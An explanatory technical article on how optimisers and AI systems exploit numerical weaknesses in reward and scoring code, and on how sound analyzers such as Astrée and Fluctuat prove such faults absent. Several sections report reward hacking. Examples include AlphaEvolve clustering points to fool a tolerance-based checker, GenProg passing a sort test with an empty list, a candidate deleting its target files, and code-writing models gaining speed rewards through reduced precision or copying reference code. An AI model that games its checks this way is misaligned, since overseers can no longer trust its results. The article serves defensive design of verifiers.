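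William Punch, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, worked with physicists looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow molecules called buckyballs. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the energy between carbon atoms, and an evolutionary algorithm searched for arrangements with the lowest total energy. According to Lehman and colleagues, the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point.

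Real atoms repel each other strongly at short distances, so this arrangement should have had an enormous energy. The account doesn't give the energy formula, but a standard kind of formula shows how a model can be accurate at normal distances and absurd near zero. The Buckingham potential combines an exponential repulsion with an attraction that grows as 1/r⁶, where r is the distance between two atoms. With made-up coefficients, it might be

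energy = 1000 · exp(−4r) − 10 / r⁶

| Distance r | Energy |
|---|---|
| 2.9 (the intended minimum) | −0.0076 |
| 0.95 (the top of the barrier) | 8.8 |
| 0.5 | −505 |
| 0.1 | about −10,000,000 |
| 0 | Minus infinity |

The repulsion cannot exceed 1,000, while the attraction grows without limit. In normal use this doesn't matter, because atoms that start at sensible distances don't have the energy to cross the barrier. But an evolutionary algorithm can place atoms anywhere, and if a random change puts two of them 0.5 apart, the candidate beats every realistic arrangement. Further changes that bring the atoms closer improve its score even more.

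This fault is a singularity, a point where the formula itself goes to infinity, so exact arithmetic would not remove it. A formula with the correct physics can still fail at exactly zero distance. In the Lennard-Jones potential, another standard model, the repulsion grows as 1/r¹² and exceeds the attraction at small r. But at r = 0, a computer that evaluates the two terms separately gets infinity minus infinity, which is NaN. The effect of that NaN depends on how the program compares scores.

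The physicists patched the model to prevent atoms from coinciding. Punch ran the search again and found another set of very low-energy arrangements, which violated a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues don't name the second law, so it's unclear whether that fault was numerical too.

The case suggests that a model's good record is a poor guide to how it will behave under optimization. The physicists had tested the model on arrangements that physicists consider, but the evolutionary search was not limited to those. The case is weaker evidence than the aircraft brake case because the account gives no date, formula or energy values.

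### Large numbers in games

Two other cases in the same collection involve numbers that grew much larger than a programmer had planned for, but an overflow did not directly create the reward in either case.

A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary algorithm to play the Atari game Q*bert. The algorithm found a sequence of moves after which the game stopped advancing to the next level and kept awarding points. The score counter restarts from zero after 99,999, and it did so many times. The best previous score was about 24,000, and the new one was nearly a million.

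If the researchers had simply added up the changes in the displayed score, each rollover would have subtracted about 100,000 points, and the total could never have exceeded 99,999, even with the bug that kept awarding points. Their code must therefore have handled the rollovers in some way. The false reward came from that bug, and Lehman and colleagues don't know what caused it.

The other case comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students' programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One student entered an evolved neural network that chose the coordinates of its moves with an exponential function, which turns an input of 20 into about 485 million. The network learned to open with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss.

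The coordinate was finite and the move was legal, so a check for NaN or infinity would have found nothing wrong. The fault was in the opponents' programs, which were written on the assumption that moves would stay close together.

### AlphaEvolve and nearly equal distances

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to write and modify programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested it on 67 mathematical problems. They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited weaknesses in the scoring instead of solving the problem.

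In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The team's first checker treated two distances as equal if they agreed to a high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so the checker counted slightly different distances as equal.

An example with two clusters of four points shows why this works. One cluster is at x = 0 and the other at x = 1, and the points in each are spread over a height of 10⁻⁸. Each point is almost exactly 1 away from the four points in the other cluster. The squared distance between two points in different clusters is 1 plus the square of their difference in height, so it is at most 1 + 10⁻¹⁶. The next float64 number above 1 is 1 + 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the computer rounds the result to 1.

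All the distances between the clusters therefore come out as exactly 1 in float64. Reducing the checker's tolerance to zero would not reject this arrangement. Requiring all points to be different wouldn't either, because float64 can store heights that differ by a fraction of 10⁻⁸. The program loses the height difference only when it adds the square of that difference to 1.

The team's general remedy is to use exact or interval arithmetic and to assume the worst wherever a measurement is uncertain. Exact arithmetic stores numbers as fractions or formulas, so 1 + 10⁻¹⁶ stays different from 1. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with lower and upper bounds guaranteed to enclose the true value. It can prove that one distance is greater than another, but overlapping intervals don't prove that two distances are equal. Exact arithmetic is therefore the more natural choice for this polygon problem.

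The team designed a conservative score for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can turn a right-angled corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve represents the sofa's path as a list of positions at particular times. A checker that tests only those times could accept a sofa that passes through the wall between them, much as Cheney's soft robots sank into the ground between time steps.

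The team counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. A simple way to guarantee this is to limit how far any point can move between checks, say to 1 millimetre, and count only points at least 1 millimetre from the walls at every check. The resulting score slightly underestimates the area that fits but never overestimates it. With the conservative score, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best possible sofa and found new designs for variants of the problem, including a three-dimensional one.

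Georgiev and colleagues mention a related weakness in checks that a function is positive everywhere. A program can't test infinitely many points, so it may test a grid. If the grid is every hundredth from 0 to 1, the function 2cos(200πx) − 1 equals 1 at every grid point, but it falls to −3 between them and averages −1. More digits of precision would not help, because the function is negative only between the tested points.

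AlphaEvolve is well suited to finding such gaps. It usually writes programs that search for solutions. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, may try millions of candidates, and starts from the best candidate found so far. If a false solution becomes the best candidate, later programs try to improve on it, and a valid solution has to beat its score to replace it.

Removing every tolerance from the score would make the search harder. In a problem about cylinders that all have to touch each other, the team used a score based on the distances between the cylinders. This worked better than counting the touching cylinders and giving minus infinity to any illegal arrangement, because it rewarded arrangements for coming closer to a solution. However, a small remaining distance does not prove that two cylinders touch.

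Some of the 67 problems involve no rounding. Constructions in finite fields, for example, consist of whole numbers that a computer can check exactly. For one of these constructions, the team used another AI system, AlphaProof, to write a complete proof in the proof checker Lean.

This is the best-documented of the numerical exploits in mathematics and physics described here. The researchers reported it soon after it happened, identified the weakness in their checker and explained how to avoid it. They had also expected to verify the results closely, which many users of reward functions don't do.

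### Programs for graphics processors

Training language models to write fast programs for graphics processors uses a similar checker. The speed reward that Baronio and colleagues used gives a correct program 1.3 if it is as fast as the reference program and 2.3 if it is twice as fast. The checker can't require a correct program's output to match the reference output exactly, because adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding.

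A common test accepts an output if

|output − reference| ≤ a + b · |reference|

where a is the absolute tolerance and b the relative tolerance. Suppose both are 0.01. Rounding an ordinary number to float16 changes it by at most about 0.05 percent, far less than the permitted 1 percent. A program can therefore do its calculations in float16, which many graphics processors handle much faster than float32, and often still pass. If the task requires float32 accuracy, the extra reward is false. If it requires only 1 percent accuracy, the program has found a legitimate improvement.

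Float16 overflows easily, so a program that passes tests with small inputs may return infinity with larger ones. The designer then rewards speed that is useless on real data.

An absolute tolerance can let a program pass without doing the calculation. If the task is to average a million random numbers between −1 and 1, the average is typically within about 0.0006 of zero, so a program that always returns zero passes a test with an absolute tolerance of 0.01. Catching that program requires either a much smaller tolerance or inputs whose average is far from zero.

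The formula implies these weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often models exploit them. Baronio and colleagues described a different kind of cheating, such as copying the reference program. A designer who sees a surprising speed-up should therefore check for copied code as well as reduced precision.

### Has a NaN ever won?

The documented cases fall into different numerical categories, and the strength of the evidence varies:

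| Type of fault | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow | Aircraft brake | First-hand account, but the exact operation is unknown |
| Singularity | Carbon atoms on one point | Brief account without the energy formula |
| Tolerance | AlphaEvolve's nearly coincident points | The researchers' own report, with a general remedy |
| Precision | Float16 in programs for graphics processors | Follows from the test formula, without a documented case here |

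Sims's evolved, twitching swimmers and Cheney's vibrating robots exploited the length of the simulator's time steps, so they belong to none of these types.

None of these cases is a confirmed example of a NaN that passed a check and earned a high score. The closest parallels involve missing data. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores them by the tests they pass. One test checked whether a program's output was sorted. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched stored files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to that candidate and others.

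Both tests looked for a mismatch and passed if they found none. A numerical checker that rejects an output only if its error exceeds 0.01 has the same weakness, because NaN > 0.01 is false. The standard comparison functions in NumPy and PyTorch reject a NaN by default, so the risk is mainly in hand-written checks and in code that overrides that default.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that NaN exploits are rare. A NaN usually ruins gradient-based training before a policy can benefit from it, which is a good reason to expect few cases there. A NaN can win in evolutionary search, but a researcher who finds one will probably fix the comparison and rerun the search without publishing anything. Lehman and colleagues say that researchers usually handle such bugs this way and mostly pass the stories on by word of mouth. Feldt's aircraft brake may have been a NaN exploit, since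 a NaN could have produced the reported zero, but the published accounts don't include the code needed to check.

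## How do Astrée and Fluctuat prove that a numerical fault cannot occur?

Testing tries particular inputs, so it can't show that a reward formula has no dangerous ones. A sound analyzer examines a program's code without running it and covers every possible run within its stated assumptions. Astrée, from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, checks C programs for errors such as division by zero and overflow. Fluctuat, from the French research agency CEA, calculates how far rounding can move a program's results from their exact values. Their developers designed them for aircraft controls and similar software, not for the Python and GPU code of most reward functions.

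### Sets in place of single values

Both tools use abstract interpretation. The analyzer replaces each variable with a set that contains every value the variable could have at that point in the program, and then performs the program's operations on these sets. The simplest kind of set is an interval, which needs only a lower and an upper bound. If x lies in [1, 2] and y in [10, 20], then x + y lies in [11, 22].

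Take the efficiency reward r = v / E for a robot with one motor. Suppose the torque lies between −1 and 1 and the speed between −10 and 10 metres per second.

| Expression | Interval |
|---|---|
| torque | [−1, 1] |
| E = torque² | [0, 1] |
| v | [−10, 10] |
| v / E | Alarm, because E can be zero |

At each division, the analyzer checks whether the divisor's interval contains zero, and raises an alarm if it does. Here the divisor E lies in [0, 1], so the analyzer raises an alarm. The alarm is correct, because E is zero when the robot switches its motor off. If the designer divides by E + 0.001 instead, the divisor lies in [0.001, 1.001] and the alarm disappears. The analyzer has then proved, without testing individual torques, that no torque in the declared range causes a division by zero.

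The bounds are also floating-point numbers, so the analyzer has to round them. It rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which can make an interval slightly too wide but never too narrow. At an if-statement, the analyzer follows both branches and merges the results into one interval that covers both.

An interval can therefore include values that no run produces. If an analyzer computes torque × torque as a product of two unrelated numbers between −1 and 1, it gets [−1, 1], although a square cannot be negative. Adding 0.001 still leaves zero inside the interval, so the analyzer raises a false alarm on the repaired formula.

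In *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations*, Monniaux (2008) recalls the well-known result that, unless memory is finite and small enough to search, no method can be sound, be fully automatic, always finish and prove every true fact. Astrée and Fluctuat have the first three properties but cannot prove every true fact. If Astrée raises no alarm, it has proved that the errors it looks for are absent. If it raises one, a person must check whether the fault is real, as Kastner (2010) explains.

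### What Astrée checks in C

Astrée looks for floating-point overflow, integer overflow, division by zero and several memory errors, such as reading past the end of an array. *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, by Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, explains that Astrée stores an interval for the ordinary values of each floating-point variable and a flag that shows whether the variable could also be an infinity or a NaN.

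After an alarm, the analysis usually continues by assuming the worst case. Following an overflow, for example, Astrée assumes that the result could be any value the type allows. This keeps one error from hiding later ones, but a single imprecise bound can then cause many false alarms further on.

Programmers often guard a division by testing the divisor first, as in "if E ≠ 0, then r = v / E". At best, an analyzer can use this test to exclude zero from the interval [0, 1], so E can still be as small as about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, the smallest positive float32 value. The quotient can then reach about 7 × 10⁴⁵, far above the float32 limit, so the analyzer reports a possible overflow instead of a possible division by zero.

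Requiring E > 10⁻³⁰ also removes the overflow alarm, because r then can't exceed 10³¹. But that limit is still 10³² times the reward for normal walking, so a program that raises no alarms can still have a reward that an agent could exploit.

The designer can also add an assertion to the code, such as r ≤ 10, and Astrée will try to prove it. Monniaux warns that Astrée's developers didn't design it to prove user-defined properties. A limit on one variable should be easier to prove than most, though, because Astrée already computes bounds of that form.

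### How an analyzer handles loops

A loop may run millions of times, so the analyzer can't follow every pass. It looks for an interval that the variable cannot leave in a single pass. If the variable starts inside that interval, it stays there however long the loop runs.

Suppose a program keeps a fading total of recent rewards, total = 0.9 · total + r, with r between 0 and 2. The total starts at zero. Its upper bound after each pass is 2, then 3.8, then 5.42, and it creeps towards 20 without ever reaching it. To finish sooner, the analyzer uses widening: whenever a bound is still growing, it raises the bound to the next value on a fixed list. With the list 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, this takes three passes:

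| Pass | Upper bound after the pass | Bound the analyzer uses next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 2 = 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 10 + 2 = 11 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 100 + 2 = 92 | 100, since 92 is below it |

The total therefore never exceeds 100, and the analyzer has ruled out overflow for a loop of any length. More passes without widening can tighten the bound to 92, then 84.8, and so on. Simpler analyzers have no such list and raise a growing bound straight to infinity. Since 0.9 times infinity is still infinity, later passes can't lower the bound, and the analyzer gives a false alarm.

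A plain sum, total = total + r, has no finite bound in exact arithmetic, so the analyzer raises an overflow alarm. In float32 this alarm is false, because rounding stops the total from growing past 33,554,432, far below the overflow threshold. The analyzer rounds its upper bound upward at each step, so the bound keeps growing after the actual total has stopped.

Astrée has a separate technique for counters that increase by at most one per loop iteration. It compares them with the number of iterations, which the user limits by declaring how long the system can run. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues added it in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2003) because interval analysis alone produced many false alarms about counters that could never overflow in practice.

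### Why intervals are not enough

Intervals don't record how variables depend on each other. Blanchet and colleagues give the example X − 0.2 · X with X in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 0.2] from [0, 1] and gets [−0.2, 1], although the true range is [0, 0.8]. Astrée avoids this by simplifying the expression to 0.8 · X first and adding a small allowance for the rounding errors of the original operations.

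That works within one expression. To relate variables across expressions, Astrée uses octagons, which are sets of constraints such as x − y ≤ 5 or x + y ≤ 5 on pairs of variables. For example, after the statement "if X > Y, set X to Y", an octagon records that X ≤ Y. If the program later finds that Y is at most 10, Astrée can infer that X is too. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of variables, so Astrée only relates small groups of variables that occur together in the code. In one program it formed 2,600 groups of about four variables each, and only 400 of them improved the result.

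Neither intervals nor octagons can exclude values from the middle of a range. For example, if a reward is score / baseline and the program accepts a baseline only below −0.1 or above 0.1, merging the two cases gives an interval for the baseline that includes zero. Astrée can keep the two cases separate until after the division, a technique its developers call trace partitioning.

Programs also store the outcome of a test and use it later:

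moving = (E ≥ 0.01)
...
if moving, then r = v / E

The division is safe, but an analyzer that stores only intervals cannot prove this at the last line because it has not stored the relationship between "moving" and E. Astrée records such relationships in decision trees, which hold one set of bounds for when "moving" is true and another for when it is false.

Some loops stay bounded for reasons that none of these techniques can express. Control programs often smooth sensor readings with a formula of the form

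x_new = a · x − b · x_previous + input

Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the partial cancellation between the two terms, so with a = 1.5 and b = 0.7 it multiplies the possible range by up to 2.2 on every pass, and the bound goes to infinity. Blanchet and colleagues found that pairs of successive values stay inside an ellipse if b is between 0 and 1 and a² is less than 4b, and built this rule into Astrée. For these values of a and b and an input no larger than 1, the ellipse keeps x below about 13.8 in exact arithmetic. Astrée adds a margin for rounding.

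The same formula describes a mass on a spring in a physics simulator. For a frictionless spring with ω = 20 radians per second and steps of 0.01 seconds, explicit Euler gives a = 2 and b = 1.04. Since b is above 1, the ellipse rule doesn't apply and an analyzer can't prove that x stays bounded. The failure is correct, because the simulated spring does overflow. With the semi-implicit method and a little friction, b falls below 1 and the proof succeeds, provided the code has this form.

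Rounding can make a stable calculation drift. If a program repeatedly divides a variable by a constant and then multiplies it by the same constant, the variable may grow slightly on each pass. Bertrane and colleagues bound this drift by assuming the worst rounding error on every pass. At 100 passes per second for ten hours, a relative error of 10⁻⁷ per pass, typical of float32, can increase a value by at most 43 percent, which is a large error but far from an overflow.

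### Results on Airbus software

Blanchet and colleagues developed these techniques by working through false alarms. They started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume practically every alarm was false. They then found the causes of these alarms and improved the analyzer.

Their main program had 132,000 lines of C and about 10,000 global variables. The initial analyzer gave 1,200 false alarms on it, while the improved one gave 11, or 3 on some versions of the program. The analysis took 1 hour and 40 minutes on an ordinary PC of the time, or 40 minutes when it reused the list of helpful octagons from an earlier run.

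According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, by November 2003 Astrée had proved that the Airbus A340's primary flight control software, a program of 132,000 lines, had no run-time errors. The analysis took 1 hour and 20 minutes and used 300 megabytes of memory. Airbus then used Astrée on the A380 before that aircraft first flew in 2005. Cousot (2007) puts the A380's flight control code at a million lines.

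These results depend on a close fit between the tool and the programs. A generator had written most of the code from diagrams, and the code used no recursion or dynamic memory allocation. Delmas and Souyris of Airbus write in *Astrée* that, to reach the precision they needed, the developers adapted the tool to a family of programs and the users then tuned it to each program. Bertrane and colleagues say that Astrée can analyze many programs but cannot analyze most of them precisely or efficiently.

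Astrée's successor, AstréeA, analyzes a less familiar kind of code, programs that run several tasks at once. After four years of work, it could analyze 1.6 million lines of Airbus software in full, but it raised many alarms, according to *INS*, a report from the French research funding agency ANR.

False alarms are less of a problem for a short reward function than for aircraft software. At one false alarm per 100 operations, a program with 100,000 operations would produce 1,000 false alarms, while a reward function with 50 would probably produce at most one, which a person could check by hand in an afternoon.

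### An alarm that looked false

Checking an alarm by hand has its own risk, because the code may look obviously correct. Monniaux describes a function, adapted from a real safety-critical system, that brings any angle into the range from −180 to 180 degrees. Reward code often needs such a function to measure how far a robot is from facing its target. The function computes

q = (x + 180) / 360
result = x − floor(q) · 360

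where floor rounds down to a whole number. Astrée would not confirm that the result stays within the range, since its lower bound came out slightly below −180. Monniaux first tried in vain to prove that the code was right, and only then looked for an input that broke it.

If x is the largest float64 number below 180, then x + 180 rounds up to exactly 360, q becomes 1, and the function returns about −180.00000000000003. The error is tiny, but programs often use an angle to look up a value in a table. An angle just below −180 then makes the program read memory before the table, which could hold a huge number or a NaN.

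The engineers who tested the original system tried the points where the function jumps and points slightly to either side, but not the floating-point numbers directly adjacent to the jumps. Monniaux estimates that random angles would trigger the fault once in 4,000 years at 100,000 calls per second. In float32, the same reasoning gives about one fault in 24 million calls, and a long training run can easily make that many.

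### How Fluctuat separates the ideal from the computed value

Astrée checks whether a program can fail. A reward can also be wrong without any failure, so Fluctuat tracks both the value each variable would have in exact arithmetic and the value the computer gets, and bounds the difference between them.

Fluctuat represents the ideal value by an affine form, a sum such as

x = x₀ + x₁ε₁ + x₂ε₂ + ...

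Here x₀, x₁ and x₂ are known numbers, and each ε is an unknown number between −1 and 1. A variable in [0, 100] becomes 50 + 50ε₁. Two variables that depend on the same unknown input share an ε, which cancels when the program subtracts one from the other. The possible combinations of values form a symmetrical shape with flat sides, called a zonotope.

Fluctuat keeps a separate affine form for the error. Every operation that rounds adds a term, labelled with the program line that caused it. As later lines add, multiply and divide, these terms grow or shrink with the values they belong to. The user can then see how much each line contributes to the error in the result.

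Fluctuat also warns about unstable tests, where the exact value and the computed value could lead to different branches of an if-statement. Suppose a reward gives a bonus of 10 points for being within 0.01 metres of a target. A rounding error of a billionth of a metre can change that reward by 10 points.

Affine forms aren't always tighter than intervals. They handle addition and subtraction well, but a product of two ε terms doesn't fit the format, so the analyzer must replace it with a new unknown. For a torque in [0, 1], the square becomes

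(0.5 + 0.5ε)² = 0.25 + 0.5ε + 0.25ε² → 0.375 + 0.5ε + 0.125η

where η is the new unknown. This form ranges from −0.25 to 1, whereas plain intervals give the correct [0, 1]. Adding 0.001 would not remove the zero, and the formula would cause a false alarm. Analyzing the torque range in smaller pieces reduces the problem, and Fluctuat can split ranges automatically. Combining the affine form with the ordinary interval would solve it at once.

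### Both methods on the same reward

The reward r = v / (E + 0.001) illustrates the advantage of affine forms. Suppose the old position x_old lies in [0, 100] metres, the robot takes a step d of at most 0.1 metres in either direction, and dt is 0.01 seconds. The code computes x_new = x_old + d and then v = (x_new − x_old) / dt.

| Quantity | Intervals | Affine form |
|---|---|---|
| x_old | [0, 100] | 50 + 50ε₁ |
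| x_new | [−0.1, 100.1] | 50 + 50ε₁ + 0.1ε₂ |
| x_new − x_old | [−100.1, 100.1] | 0.1ε₂ |
| v | Up to 10,010 m/s | 10ε₂, so up to 10 m/s |
| r at E = 0 | Up to 10,010,000 | Up to 10,000 |

The interval calculation allows the robot to be at 0 metres before the step and at 100.1 metres after it. In the affine forms, the term 50ε₁ cancels and only the step remains. Astrée's octagons can also limit the difference to the step if both positions are in the same group, because x_new − x_old ≤ 0.1 is the kind of constraint they store.

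This works only if the analyzed code includes the line that computes x_new. If the designer analyzes the reward function alone and declares both positions as inputs between 0 and 100, the analysis treats them as independent, and even affine forms allow 10,000 metres per second. For such cases, Fluctuat has an instruction that limits how much an input can change between consecutive passes of a loop.

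Both methods prove that the new formula never divides by zero or overflows. The affine result also shows that a robot can still exploit the formula without any numerical error. If it moves at 10 metres per second with its motor off, it earns 10,000 per step, which is 100,000 times the reward for walking as intended.

The rounding errors come on top of this. In float32, with E close to zero, the largest possible contributions to r are roughly:

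| Operation | Contribution to the error in r |
|---|---|
| x_new = x_old + d | 0.38 |
| x_new − x_old | 0.0004 |
| Division by dt, including the rounding of 0.01 | 0.0007 |
| E = torque² | 0.0002 |
| E + 0.001, including the rounding of 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| Final division | 0.0005 |

The first line causes more than 99 percent of the total. Between 64 and 128 metres, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 0.0000076 metres apart, so storing x_new can shift it by up to 0.0000038 metres. Dividing by 0.01 and then by 0.001 multiplies this shift by 100,000, giving at most 0.38, nearly four times the reward per step for genuine walking.

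The designer can use this breakdown to see where a repair would help. More precise divisions would change almost nothing. Storing positions in float64 would reduce the largest contribution to less than a billionth, and computing the speed directly from d would remove it. Neither change would affect the 10,000 that a coasting robot can earn.

### Fluctuat on avionics routines

*Towards an industrial use of FLUCTUAT on safety-critical avionics software*, by Delmas, Goubault and colleagues from Airbus and the Fluctuat team, describes the tool's use on small numerical routines. For confidentiality, they used code similar to Airbus's own, not the real flight software.

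Delmas and colleagues used Fluctuat to analyse a routine that approximates the arctangent with a short fraction. They declared the input as any finite float64 number, and in 10 milliseconds Fluctuat proved that rounding changes the result by at most 4.83 × 10⁻¹⁶. This bound covers the difference between the computed fraction and the exact fraction, not between the fraction and the true arctangent. At x = 1, the exact fraction is 19/24, or about 0.7917, while the arctangent is about 0.7854. This difference is about 13 trillion times the bound on the rounding error. Similarly, Fluctuat can show that a program computes a reward formula accurately, but not that the formula rewards the right behaviour.

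A second routine looks up the sine of an angle in a table of 361 values and interpolates between them. The first analysis gave infinite bounds and a warning that converting a very large angle to an integer might be undefined. After the engineers restricted the input, Fluctuat still reported possible results of up to 3 × 10¹², compared with 1.5 in exact arithmetic. The cause was the angle fault that Monniaux had described, which could make the program read past the end of the table.

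The engineers added one more entry to the table to prevent this. They then split the range from −180 to 180 degrees into 720 equal parts, but after four hours the error bound was still 0.0175, much worse than the table's accuracy of 0.0001. A trial with sample values suggested errors of about 10⁻¹⁶, so the analysis was probably too coarse. When they treated each table point separately from the gaps between points, which required understanding both the routine and the tool, Fluctuat proved a bound of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ in 97 seconds.

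The third example is a smoothing filter that runs for any number of steps. Its results show how running time buys precision:

| Analysis | Time | Proved range of the output | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 41 s | −6.30 to 7.96 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Medium | 167 s | −5.18 to 6.84 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Fine | 418 s | −5.12 to 6.78 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Following the first 100 steps one by one gave a range of only −1.09 to 2.76, so even the fine analysis overestimates the width about threefold. This is harmless when checking for overflow, but it could prevent the analysis from proving a useful limit on a reward.

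Fluctuat can also search for inputs that bring the output close to a proved limit. For a version of the filter with uncertain coefficients, it proved that the output stays below 6.33 during the first 200 steps, then found inputs that produce 5.34, so the true maximum must lie between these values. On a reward function, such a search would give the designer a candidate exploit before any training.

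These routines are at most a few dozen lines long. Delmas and colleagues mention a successful analysis of a 33,000-line program for a European cargo spacecraft, but they call Fluctuat a research prototype and describe its industrial use as the next step.

### What "sound" assumes

A proof about a program holds only if the computer behaves as the analyzer assumes. Bertrane and colleagues write that an Astrée result is "only sound with respect to the chosen assumptions". Monniaux collects cases where reasonable assumptions about floating-point arithmetic turned out to be false.

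Several problems involve the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Older Intel processors calculate with 80-bit numbers and round them to 64 bits only when the program moves them to memory. A divisor E of 2⁻¹¹²² is nonzero in 80 bits and passes the test E ≠ 0, but it becomes zero if the compiler stores it in memory before the division. Adding a line that prints a value can cause this, so the fault may appear or vanish when the programmer looks for it. Compilers for 64-bit PCs normally avoid the 80-bit unit, but this can still happen on other systems.

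Many processors can also calculate a · b + c in one operation that rounds only once, and the compiler may use it without a warning. Ordinarily x · x − x · x is exactly zero, but with the combined operation one of the products stays unrounded, and the result can be a tiny negative number. If the program then takes the square root, it gets NaN where the source code seemed to guarantee zero.

Some compiler options go further and trade correctness for speed. With -ffast-math, GCC may assume that NaN never occurs. Monniaux wrote the minimum of x and y in four ways that agree on ordinary numbers. When x is NaN and y is 1, two should return 1 and two should return NaN. GCC translated all four into the same instruction, which returns 1. A designer who had chosen a comparison that lets NaN through would lose that protection without changing the source code.

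The rounding mode is another assumption. Programs nearly always round to the nearest number, and library authors test other modes much less. In one version of the GNU C library, when the processor was set to round upward, the exponential function returned about 2⁵⁰² for an input of 1 and a negative number for another input. A reward computed as exp(v) would have shown a false spike of about 10¹⁵¹ at v = 1. The maintainers later fixed the function. Analyzers must also guard against such errors, because they use directed rounding to compute their own bounds.

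Even in the normal mode, library functions can return different results on different systems. IEEE 754 requires exact rounding for basic arithmetic and square roots, but Monniaux found no such guarantee for sines or exponentials. For the sine of 14,885,392,687, two common systems gave 1.671 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.480 × 10⁻¹⁰, a difference of more than 11 percent. Astrée needs either the source code of each library function or a short substitute that specifies which values the function can return, and the proof is invalid if the substitute is wrong.

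An analyzer can account for some of these differences by treating every optional rounding as something that may or may not happen and enlarging its error margins accordingly. The proof then holds for any of the allowed translations, but the analyzer raises more false alarms. Analyzing the machine code itself leaves no doubt about what the compiler did, but it is much harder. Airbus relies on its development process. According to Delmas and colleagues, its compiler performs no unsafe optimizations, and engineers can trace the machine code back to the source.

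Declared input ranges are the assumption most likely to fail for a reward function. Astrée lets users declare, for example, that four variables describe a rotation and have a combined length within a given interval, and it does not check this. The proof that r = v / (E + 0.001) never exceeds about 10,000 depends on the declared limit of 0.1 metres per step. But a simulated robot can move 1,000 kilometres in one step and still pass MuJoCo's checks. With its motor off, its reward would be 10¹¹, and the proof would still be formally correct.

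Bertrane and colleagues recommend that control software accept any value its sensors could deliver, including wrong ones. For a reward function, this means declaring the widest possible input range and having the code reject steps longer than 0.1 metres. The analyzer can then derive the limit from the program instead of relying on the designer's assumption. The designer should write the test so that NaN fails it too.

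## Can these analyzers be used on real reward code?

These analyzers can be used on real reward code, but usually not directly. Most sound analyzers for floating-point code read C, while designers usually write reward functions in Python with NumPy, PyTorch or JAX, often to run on GPUs. A designer can rewrite the reward in C or analyze the tensor operations that the Python code performs. In both cases the proof covers only the inputs the designer declares, and an unstable simulator can produce inputs outside that set. No published work appears to have applied a sound floating-point analyzer to a reward function or a learning environment, so the evidence that these analyzers would work comes from other kinds of code.

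### What the tools can read

Astrée reads C and C++, and Fluctuat reads C and Ada. Polyspace, a commercial analyzer, reads C, C++ and Ada and looks for overflow, underflow, division by zero and the spread of NaNs, according to *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (2026). Frama-C, an open-source set of analyzers from two French research institutes, reads C. None of them can read a PyTorch reward such as

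r = v / (torque.square().sum() + 0.001)

In this calculation, Python calls compiled library code to do the arithmetic. That code differs between CPUs and GPUs, so an analyzer needs either the code or a description of what each operation does.

In reinforcement learning, researchers have used abstract interpretation, the method behind these tools, to check policies rather than reward calculations. In *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023) train policies that come with a proof of robustness and derive a bound on the worst total reward. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* proves that a neural network controlling a physical system keeps it safe indefinitely. These proofs concern the policy's behaviour and assume that the reward is calculated correctly.

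### Rewriting the reward in C

Most reward functions are short enough to translate into C in an hour or two, but the translation can change the arithmetic. Suppose a PyTorch reward runs in float16 and divides by E + 10⁻⁸ to avoid division by zero. 10⁻⁸ is too small for float16 and rounds to zero, so the denominator is still zero when E is zero. In C, the constant 1e-8 is a float64 by default, and adding it to a smaller type gives a float64 result. An analyzer would therefore prove that the C version never divides by zero, even though the PyTorch version does when E is zero.

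Calling the analyzed C function from Python during training avoids such mismatches. This suits simulators that run on a CPU. With a GPU simulator, copying the state to the CPU at every step would slow training. CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs, is close enough to C++ that the same function can often be compiled for both CPU and GPU. But NVIDIA's compiler merges multiplications and additions into single operations by default, which is one of the differences Monniaux warned about.

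Frama-C's manual describes a value analyzer, Eva, that checks divisors for zero as Astrée does. Eva can also track non-finite values. Its floating-point intervals store two bounds and whether the value may be NaN, according to OCaml's *package frama-c*.

The designer still has to choose where to check for NaN. In C, another hand-written limit, `r < 10 ? r : 10`, turns NaN into 10. An analyzer that checked only the result would correctly prove that the reward is never NaN and never above 10, even though a failed calculation earns the maximum. The designer should therefore have the analyzer raise an alarm wherever a NaN first arises.

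The analyzer also needs a small program that calls the reward function with the right range of inputs, and a substitute for every library function whose source is missing. TrustInSoft (2026), a French company that sells a code analyzer, announced in April that its tool can now generate both with AI. This should reduce the work the C route requires, but a wrong substitute would still invalidate the proof.

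### Mopsa and Python

Mopsa is an open-source analyzer that analyzes Python code directly. Its *User Manual* describes it as a sound academic tool for a large subset of C and a smaller subset of Python 3. Mopsa doesn't support recursive Python functions and covers only part of the standard library. It also needs the source code of the whole program, or substitutes for the missing parts.
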